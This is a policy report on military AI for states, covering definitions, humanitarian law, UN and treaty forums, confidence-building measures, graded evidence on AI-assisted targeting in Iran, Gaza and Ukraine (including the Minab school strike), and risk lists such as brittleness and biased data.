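# Military AI and international security: risks, governance options and confidence-building measures for states

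## What is military AI, and which rules and forums already apply to it?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from predicting when a truck engine will fail to steering a missile. Neither "military" nor "AI" has a settled meaning. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), loosely describes AI as systems that learn, solve problems, predict and take decisions at a level people associate with human intelligence, and adds that no universal definition exists. What counts as military also varies by country. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), points out that some governments send soldiers to guard borders, fight organised crime or bring relief after floods, while others keep them for war.

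Much of this software is not used in weapons. Persi Paoli and colleagues sort its uses into command and control (helping commanders plan and direct operations), intelligence, autonomy for uncrewed vehicles and cyber operations, logistics, training, and office work such as recruitment. The techniques vary too. A language model that summarises reports has little in common with an image classifier on a drone. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on the military debate, argues that people debating "AI" should say which system they mean, because a criticism that holds for one kind may fail for another.

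Governments disagree mostly about two kinds of military AI. A decision-support system analyses data and suggests targets, assessments or courses of action to a person, who then decides. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, as Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

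Drones and autonomous weapons are different categories, although news reports often treat them as the same. Many armed drones have a remote pilot who picks the target and fires. Some naval guns fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon even though they use no machine learning, only radar readings and fixed rules, to shoot down incoming missiles. The same image-recognition model can help an analyst make a decision, or replace that decision when it is built into a munition that dives at whatever the model recognises.

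Diplomats have argued for years over how broad the definition should be. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook, reports that India, Japan and Singapore want it to cover only weapons able to identify, select and engage a target, because they fear a looser definition would include guided missiles. Switzerland, the United Kingdom and most others answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that making identification a separate condition would narrow the talks too far. China, Israel, Russia and the United States have insisted on the word "lethal". Most states would drop it, because a weapon can injure people or wreck buildings without killing anyone.

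### One strike, from sensor to release

Suppose an army is looking for a rocket launcher that fires from the edge of a town. Armed forces call the procedure for such cases the targeting cycle. They divide it in different ways, but the work runs roughly like this:

1. Drones, satellites and radio receivers collect data over the town. Recognition software can scan the video and flag anything shaped like a launcher, which spares analysts hours of watching empty roads.
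2. Analysts work out what the object is. Software can combine the image with intercepted calls and earlier firing points, and attach a score to the match.
3. Staff officers propose the launcher as a target and rank it against others. Software can draw up that list or reorder it.
4. Planners choose a weapon, an aim point and a time, and estimate the harm to civilians. Software can model the blast, look up how many people live nearby, and suggest a smaller warhead or a later hour.
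5. A commander, often with a legal adviser, approves the strike or refuses it. By now most of what the commander knows about the launcher may have passed through software.
6. A crew releases the weapon. Software may steer it to the launcher that the commander approved. In an autonomous weapon, software also picks the object to hit.

Armed forces can use decision support at any point before weapon release. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, notes that they often use it to identify people and objects, match weapons to targets and estimate collateral damage. These uses fall under the second and fourth steps above. Persi Paoli and colleagues think such tools could improve both speed and quality, since they can process live data and propose options faster than a human staff.

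With an autonomous weapon, the commander approves the attack before a specific target has been found, rather than after. The commander bases that approval on an area, a period and a type of target. The weapon then finds and identifies a target itself, and nobody looks at that target before the warhead reaches it.

That difference explains why autonomous weapons drew diplomats' attention first. Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that scholars have written comparatively little about decision-support systems, although armed forces increasingly build them into targeting. A person still approves the strike, but Zhou and Greipl (2024) warn in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, a post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, that the way these systems work makes it harder for that person to exercise judgement.

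### The law of attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs military strikes whichever software the army uses. Its main texts are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. Its basic rules on attack also bind states that have not joined the Protocols, because those rules are customary law. In the UN General Assembly resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (December 2024), states affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life, from design to decommissioning. Bruun and colleagues record that states have also agreed by consensus that humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines".

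Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. In case of doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian. They may attack a launcher but not a farm truck carrying pipes, even if the truck looks like a launcher from above. Camera images are a poor basis for judging a person's status, which depends more on role and conduct than on appearance. Persi Paoli and colleagues give the example of a place where civilians customarily carry arms. A system may report these civilians as threats if its training data left out that custom.

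Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Commanders must make this judgement beforehand, with the information they have at the time. The law provides no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so the judgement cannot be reduced to a calculation. Software could still help a conscientious commander by providing better figures on blast radius, population density and timing, and several governments count this among the benefits of military AI. However, a commander in a hurry might treat the software's estimate as the answer rather than as one input.

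Under the third rule, precautions in attack, planners and commanders must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that keep civilian harm down, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also call off the strike if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. If children walk up to the launcher, a crew watching by video can abort. A crew that sent an autonomous weapon into the area an hour earlier can abort only if the weapon still has a link and somebody is watching it. According to Anews, the Red Cross has warned that such weapons make it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians because it is difficult to predict and limit what they do.

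The same duties apply to attacks planned with decision-support software. In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an outside report on computing in military decision-making, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cites the customary rules on proportionality and precautions. The people who plan an attack must meet these obligations even if a program gives them a bad recommendation. States disagree about whether existing law is enough for autonomous weapons or whether a treaty should specify the role humans must play.

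Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts this review by its own procedure and need not publish the result. The United States, Israel and India have not joined the Protocol, though the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy.

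This procedure is harder to apply to AI. A shell behaves in battle much as it did on the test range, but an AI system's performance can shift with new data, and a system that passes its tests in a desert may fail in snow. Persi Paoli and colleagues therefore want legal reviews repeated over a system's life. It is less clear whether Article 36 covers decision-support software at all. A program that ranks targets is not itself a weapon, so the case for reviewing it depends on reading "means or method of warfare" broadly enough to include software that helps choose whom to attack.

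### Two forums and how they decide

Governments discuss these questions mainly in two places. One is the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which covers disarmament and international security and includes all 193 member states (UN News, 2018). It holds a general debate, then thematic discussions, then acts on draft texts, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament and International Security (First Committee)*. It sends the texts it approves to the full Assembly. The UN Charter lets the Assembly make recommendations on disarmament, as the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will notes, but they are not binding.

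Voting is normal in the UN General Assembly. Of the 63 drafts adopted at the 2025 session, 49 went to a vote, according to *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper from the UN disarmament office. Since no single government can stop a text, supporters can commission reports, convene meetings and put opponents on record. In December 2025 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, over the objections of Russia and the United States. The opponents can still ignore it. Ebo and Prizeman add that diplomats like to reuse "agreed language" from earlier texts, and are less likely to accept wording that passed by vote.

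The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, restricts or bans particular weapons through separate protocols, each binding only the states that accept it. The protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The parties take decisions by consensus, which requires only that no state formally objects, so a government may let a text through even if it dislikes parts of it. The treaty's article on new protocols does not mention consensus. According to Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on these talks, it says only that states adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which states have taken to mean consensus.

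Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has led the convention's work on autonomous weapons. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", a phrase that let governments for and against a binding treaty work on the same document. The group did agree on elements. At the parties' review conference in November 2026, however, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Delegates continued informally and agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, though the decision does not mention a legally binding one. The experts are to report in 2028. When every party has a veto, any deal tends towards the lowest common denominator, as the Los Angeles Times put it in *Nations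 agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Russia is not solely responsible for this. Stanciuc reports that EU diplomats in Geneva named the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and several others as also resisting binding rules. Ebo and Prizeman note that the consensus rule in another UN disarmament body lets states hide behind the one delegation that objects.

Consensus keeps countries with large arsenals in the talks, including those that doubt the need for any new rule. Voting produces texts faster but loses some of those countries. When talks under the convention failed to deliver a full ban on anti-personnel mines in the mid-1990s, Canada invited willing states to negotiate one elsewhere, and a similar group later banned cluster munitions. The Assembly itself adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. States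 also voted to adopt the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, in negotiations that no nuclear-armed state attended. Ebo and Prizeman suggest that voting suits some subjects better than others. It could plausibly win broad support for rules based on humanitarian law, whereas limits on possessing nuclear weapons mean little without the states that have them. Autonomous weapons fall between these cases, because the rules at issue are humanitarian but the states that build the most advanced weapons are among the sceptics.

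Until 2024 these UN discussions covered only autonomous weapons. Governments had begun to discuss military AI more broadly outside the UN, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023, and through a political declaration that the United States launched the same year. On 24 December 2024 the Assembly, on the First Committee's recommendation, adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain. In it, the Assembly asked for states' views on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which brought decision support into the UN's work. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarised the replies.

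### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a step that makes a state's military conduct easier for other states to understand, such as advance notice of an exercise, an exchange of information or a hotline between defence ministries. It lowers the risk that one side mistakes a routine act for an attack. Arms control limits how many weapons a state may have, what kind, or how it may use them. A missile treaty, for example, may require a state to destroy missiles while inspectors watch, whereas announcing a missile test does not require it to give any up.

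Rivals can adopt confidence-building measures even while they disagree about what to ban. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief on military AI, calls such measures necessary, particularly between the United States and China, because armed forces are adopting AI faster than governments are making rules for it.

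## Where are armed forces using AI, and what is known about the results?

Armed forces have used AI in targeting in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine, but they publish little about how often it goes wrong. Outsiders learn about errors mostly from unnamed officials, from reporters, and from investigators who study satellite images and wreckage. The strength of the evidence varies even within a single case, so the main claims below carry a grade. An "official" claim is a public statement by a government or armed force about its own conduct. A "well reported" claim is one that several news organisations or investigators back with officials' accounts, documents or images. An "alleged" claim depends on a few unnamed people, or on one side in a war describing the other. Official claims can still be self-serving, particularly about how well a weapon works.

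### Maven in the strikes on Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Google, an early contractor, left after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), an interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project. The data company Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System, which puts many military data feeds on one map. US Central Command (Centcom), the American headquarters for the Middle East, used it in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

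Maven helped with most of the steps between the first image and the commander's approval. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a March speech by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications, then picked out the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed a plan of attack, including the munitions. Commanders had previously consulted eight or nine separate systems.

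Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Klare writes that staff could use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by importance and draw up new lists once damage reports came in. Accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not create targets directly and instead helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over the limits the company set on military use.

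Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, confirmed on 11 March that AI was being used in the campaign against Iran. He said AI tools had cut tasks that used to take hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not name the tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026).

Centcom said it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its Iran operations, which Adm. Brad Cooper called nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Cooper told Congress in May that there had been over 13,500 strikes in 38 days, or about 355 a day (*Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services*, 2026).

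Nobody has published how many of those targets Maven generated and how many it only displayed. Manson cautions that AI alone did not produce the first day's thousand targets. The campaign also needed aircraft, missiles and crews, and the United States flew more than 10,200 sorties. The best evidence of what the software changed comes from people involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry. They told the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) that staff had needed hours to prepare target lists in earlier conflicts, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

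### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times counted more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. American responsibility is well reported, but the US government has not publicly accepted it.

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American intelligence analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff therefore entered the site into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it was among the recommended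 targets for the first day.

Officials involved in the inquiry blame several failures. Planners were rushing to meet the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack. Some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

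Other officials told The New York Times in March that they thought a common human error was more likely than a failure of new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that human reviewers who did not compare new satellite photos with old ones had little reason to doubt the military label.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. People gave the software a wrong label, which it passed on quickly, and no published evidence suggests that an algorithm mistook a school for a barracks. It is unclear whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. The Decoder reports that analysts had reviewed the building several times over the years without anyone correcting the database, so extra time alone might not have helped. Targeting staff can also check the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting,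 but it is not known whether anyone did so here. The claim that over-reliance on AI contributed is best treated as an allegation, because the people making it are close to the inquiry but unnamed, and Palantir rejects any blame.

In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because US forces had acted recklessly in failing to confirm that the building was a military objective, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission did not determine what role software played. The US State Department gives the report no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

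### How accurate the software is

The published figures on Maven's accuracy are old and measure only image recognition. In Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites these figures and an earlier US Air Force warning about an experimental targeting program. In 2021, that program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, which a general blamed on the training data.

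Recognition software has improved since then, so these scores probably understate what Maven can do today. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran. More accurate recognition would not have saved the school in Minab, because the error was in a database entry.

US forces began using Maven's algorithms in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased after that, with no evidence that the software reduced it. This weakens the claim that early Maven made strikes safer, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase. The number and type of strikes can change for other reasons, and the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes the algorithms assisted.

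### Target recommendation in Gaza

Israel's military has acknowledged using software to find targets in Gaza. One system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), directs analysts to buildings and other objects with possible links to armed groups. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), former military chief Aviv Kochavi said that Israel had previously produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in one day during the May 2021 operation. These official figures count proposed targets, which may never be struck. In June 2024 the military said that analysts must investigate each suggestion independently, that an authorised officer must approve it, and that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes".

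The allegations centre on a second system, Lavender, which identifies people. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, is based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each proposed target and adding only a "stamp of approval". Sources also said an internal check had found roughly one in ten identifications to be wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. It is not known how many of them Israel attacked.

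Israel describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says an entry in it does not make someone a lawful target. Human Rights Watch found that Israeli military publications describe methods for linking a person to an armed group through social contacts, shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone and address. People who flee bombing also change phones and addresses. However, Human Rights Watch could not fully establish which data Lavender itself uses.

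The dispute therefore depends on what officers did between the recommendation and the strike. If they investigated each name, as the military says, they could have removed the people listed by mistake, and it would matter much less that a tenth of the list was wrong. If they spent 20 seconds on each name, most errors probably got through. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak criticize Lavender in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site Netzpolitik. They discuss a legal analysis that concludes the system violates humanitarian law.

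Software does not account for all the harm in Gaza, because people set the rules for attacks. Two of Abraham's sources alleged that early rules allowed attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians alongside one junior militant. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a newer +972 investigation, argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The most detailed summary is *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu*, by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, and its headline calls the Israeli army genocidal. According to that summary, the chief of staff told the cabinet 48 hours into the campaign that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. By the 35th day the army had announced 15,000.

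Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, but no public record shows how many of those people died in strikes on targets first recommended by software.

### Drones and machine guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, software often takes control of a small drone at the end of an attack that a pilot has begun. Jamming can cut the pilot's radio link in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and close to the enemy. With machine guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the software steers the drone into it even if the link fails. The pilot still chooses the target but can't call off the attack once the link is lost.

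Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that a human operator always gives the final command, "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". Other Ukrainian drone companies told the outlet the same. Matviyuk said the operator is also needed because automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets, which troops camouflage. He said it works better in large offensives, where vehicles move in the open. The companies were describing their own products, and military units may use them differently.

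Ukraine also uses decision support, including Delta, a system that gathers battlefield data. The United States provided similar support from 2022, using AI to look for Russian equipment and passing on "points of interest", a term that let Washington avoid saying it was choosing targets. Manson describes one case in which Ukrainian forces hit a suspected Russian mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the American tip. The case is well reported, but one success does not show how often the tips were wrong.

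Evidence on the Russian side is weaker. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets with an onboard computer. If so, the V2U fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. But this remains an allegation by Russia's enemy, and it does not include how often the drone chose a target without help or how often it chose correctly. The effect of machine guidance on civilians is unknown for both armies, because casualty monitors can often tell that a drone killed someone but rarely whether a pilot or a program was steering.

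### Sudan and China

In Sudan's civil war, which began in 2023, the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have both carried out many drone strikes. The strikes alone are not evidence of AI, since a remote pilot or satellite navigation may have guided the drones. Investigators would need a recovered guidance computer or testimony about the software to count a strike as a case of military AI. The harm from drones in Sudan is well reported, but a role for AI in it should be treated as unproven.

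China's armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so there are no battlefield results to assess. China's 2019 defence white paper predicted a shift towards "intelligent" warfare, and *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites reports of Chinese experiments with both strategic and tactical decision support. Such experiments show what interests the armed forces, but not whether the software would work against an opponent that uses jamming, concealment and deception.

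### What supports the case for these tools

Supporters make three claims for these tools, and the evidence is strongest for speed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 a team of 20 in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. The corps' first trial in 2020 had gone poorly, so the gain took about two years of adjustment. Palantir's chief technology officer, whose company sells such software, has made a bolder claim that one person did in two weeks what 50 to 100 planners did in six months before the 2003 invasion, and produced twice as many targets. Neither comparison measures whether the targets were correct.

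Faster targeting also does not guarantee success in war. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of Iranian targets was mostly exhausted. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still striking US forces in the region as of late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

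There is less evidence for the claim that AI improves precision. Manson says that Maven's backers hoped it would improve accuracy and protect civilians. Early on, though, Microsoft's algorithms struggled with fine distinctions, and the company reduced its categories to two, people and vehicles, which could not help anyone tell a fighter from a child. Manson adds that the algorithms later improved, particularly during the US effort to support Ukraine.

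AI could plausibly help armed forces protect civilians, but this is largely untested. People make terrible targeting errors without AI. In 1988 the crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and in 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Software could compare each proposed target with public maps and recent images and send mismatches to a person. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them.

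These checks depend on connected data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied ammunition resupply and air sortie planning, and found that the main obstacle to using AI was access to information that units keep in their own slides and spreadsheets. The 2019 note about the school in Minab was inaccessible for a similar reason.

### Why a strike rarely reveals whether AI was at fault

When a missile is sent to the wrong coordinates, investigators can identify the weapon from its fragments and the aim point from the damage, but the damage doesn't show whether an analyst or a program proposed the coordinates. To judge the software, they need a record of what it recommended, what the officer saw and for how long, and what other evidence was available. The armed force holds that record and usually classifies it.

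According to Shabibi, Maven's role in a 2019 strike in Syria stayed secret until 2026, when Manson's book revealed it. During the US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

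Even with the records, "AI error" can be hard to define. In Minab, an old label passed through a database, a ranking tool and several reviewers, and an investigator could reasonably blame any of them. A company also wants to protect its product, a commander may prefer to blame the data, and critics of military AI may see its influence in strikes that would have happened anyway.

Official inquiries could settle some of this, but governments control when the findings are published. When reporters asked about AI's role in Minab, Hegseth's office sent them to Centcom, which declined to comment because of the pending investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Officials later said that the inquiry had been all but complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran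 school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November. In Gaza, Israel had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, according to TRT Haber's summary of the +972 investigation. The summary also repeats an allegation that the army recorded as terrorists all the people it killed after an algorithm had marked them, which, if true, means the army's own files would not show the system's mistakes.

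Armed forces themselves may not know the results of their use of AI. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often result from assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI can repeat this kind of mistake faster. He thinks a military that does not assess the effects of its strikes afterwards cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

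## Which risks do briefing papers for states identify, and how do the systems fail?

The record of military AI in war is patchy and mostly secret, so governments forming a position on it also turn to papers about what could go wrong. UN bodies produced the main ones between 2023 and 2025. UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) mapped the risks as groundwork for talks on confidence-building measures. After the General Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI, UNIDIR published a briefing note, *AI in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025), which gave them background, points to consider and suggested reading for their replies. Persi Paoli and colleagues drew on that note in their longer road map, for example when they argued that AI could help commanders judge proportionality.

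The Secretary-General published the replies in June 2025, in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). Thirty-one states and the European Union had answered by the deadline, among them China, Russia, India, Israel, Iran and Ukraine. Neither the United States nor any sub-Saharan African government had. The summary attributes most views to "several States" or to no one, so only the annexed replies show which governments hold them. In *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) add that some technical experts never hear of such calls for submissions, and that organisations in the Global South often lack the capacity to answer.

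### The risks on each list

| Level | Taxonomy (Puscas) | Road map (Persi Paoli and colleagues) | Secretary-General's report (United Nations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Failure in new conditions; badly specified tasks; attacks that copy, corrupt or slow a model | Scarce or biased data; opacity; difficult testing; cyberattacks; faults where systems combine | Malfunction and design flaws; data poisoning; bias; opacity; poor testing; errors in target selection |
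| Its use by people | Too much or too little trust in the machine | Too much or too little trust; poor training; unclear responsibility for unlawful strikes | Excessive trust; loss of human control; unclear accountability; reliance on outside suppliers |
| Relations between states | Miscalculation; escalation; spread of AI and of weapons of mass destruction | Very fast escalation; arms race; spread to armed groups; disinformation | Miscalculation and escalation; arms race; wider gaps between states; spread to armed groups; AI in nuclear command |
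| Little or nothing on | Law and accountability | Dependence on suppliers; language-model agents | How each failure comes about |

The lists contain little about likelihood. Puscas quotes a US standards agency's definition of risk, which combines how probable an event is with how much damage it would do, but the taxonomy deliberately leaves priorities to later talks. The Secretary-General's summary lists errors in target selection alongside excessive energy consumption. A defence ministry would have to estimate the probabilities from its own tests and exercises.

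The gaps matter most to states that buy military AI rather than build it. Arguello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, a policy brief based on remarks at UN talks in June 2026, warns that such states may become dependent on their suppliers. It recommends checks before signing a contract, including whether the buyer can audit the system and how it would retire the system securely. Buyers also share the risk that a fault in a widely used model will appear in every copy, but none of the three lists has a heading for this risk.

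In his own conclusions, the Secretary-General accepted that AI could make operations more accurate and reduce human error, and said the chief challenge was to preserve human responsibility and accountability. He called machines with the power and discretion to kill "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant", and urged nuclear-armed states to agree that people will make any decision on using nuclear weapons. He also warned that civilian AI is moving into military use, which makes oversight harder.

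The governments that replied were more divided. Many stressed human control, but others thought phrases such as "meaningful human control" were too vague, and one view was that the phrase could hold back legitimate research. Some wanted binding rules, while others saw no present need for new law. The Secretary-General asked the Assembly to set up a dedicated process, and the Assembly agreed to an informal exchange. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), the exchange took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026 and was the first UN gathering on the subject.

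### The benefits on the same lists

States told the Secretary-General that speed was a main advantage of AI, in analysing information and reaching decisions. Several expected AI to make fewer errors than people. States also named many uses outside combat, such as predicting when equipment needs repair, detecting intrusions into computer networks, disposing of unexploded bombs and searching for survivors in remote places. Some thought AI could help monitor ceasefires and verify arms control agreements. Others expected it to help investigators establish how civilians had died, so that those responsible could be held to account.

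Persi Paoli and colleagues describe software that can route supply convoys, allocate spare parts, create realistic opponents for training exercises and support medical care for troops in the field. They add that uncrewed vehicles with more autonomy can keep working where communications fail. They also point out that these support systems attract attacks, because an armed force cannot mobilise without them.

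Most of these gains are still expectations, and evidence from recent wars strongly supports only the gain in speed. Speed also creates a danger, and the Secretary-General's list of concerns begins with people having less time to decide. Whether it helps civilians depends on how a headquarters uses the hours saved. Fewer mistakes should get through if staff spend that time checking each target, but total mistakes could rise if they spend it adding targets, even when the software makes fewer errors per target than people did.

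### Unfamiliar conditions

A machine-learning model finds statistical patterns in examples and applies them to new data. It works best when the new data resemble the examples. Engineers call a change in the data "distributional shift" and a model that fails on unfamiliar data "brittle". Puscas gives the example of a model that has seen thousands of pictures of ships and still fails to recognise one when the weather changes. Because a brittle model may still perform very well on familiar data, a system can pass its trials and then fail in the field.

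Maven's poor results in bad weather in 2024 fit this pattern, and a newer test suggests that telling military from civilian objects is still a problem. The American startup Vals AI gave leading American and Chinese models drone and satellite images in simulated combat operations, according to *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства*, a report from the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika. The models often selected civilians, ambulances, and wounded or surrendering soldiers. In one scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 selected the school in Minab in 70% of cases. These were general-purpose models in a simulation, so the result does not give the error rate of a fielded targeting system. It is, however, evidence against the idea that stronger general models will by themselves learn to distinguish military from civilian targets.

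A model's flags can also become less reliable in a new place even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a drone's software flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones, such as buses. On a test range where half the vehicles are military, 95 out of every 100 flagged vehicles are military. Over a city with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, the software correctly flags 95 military vehicles and wrongly flags 495 civilian ones, so about five in six flagged vehicles are civilian. A ministry that relied only on the test-range result would wrongly expect about 95% of flagged vehicles to be military.

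The harm from such errors depends on where they happen. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022) notes that a mistake in planning a mission need not raise tensions, whereas a drone that strays over a border during a crisis could. The 2023 taxonomy develops the drone example into a scenario in which a surveillance drone navigates partly by camera, as protection against jamming of its satellite signal. Its navigation software learned from real and simulated flights, but it fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and villages, and the drone crosses into a neighbour's airspace. The neighbour could easily read this as a provocation.

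### Poor data and badly set goals

Armed forces often have little relevant data to train a model on, and what they have may be incomplete or biased. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a surveillance drone that classifies a civilian man as a combatant because its training data treated most combatants as men. Such biases are hard to remove, partly because the data may contain no direct measure of what the force wants to know. A photograph can't show whether someone belongs to an armed group, so a model must rely on indirect signs that may mislead, such as the changes of phone and address described in Israeli military publications.

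An AI system can learn a misleading link between things that often appear together, which Puscas calls a spurious correlation. If a surveillance vehicle repeatedly detects trees near warehouses, its system might learn to treat trees as a sign of a warehouse. That link could hold throughout the trials and fail in another area. More data from the same area would only strengthen it, so testers need examples that break the link, such as warehouses on bare ground.

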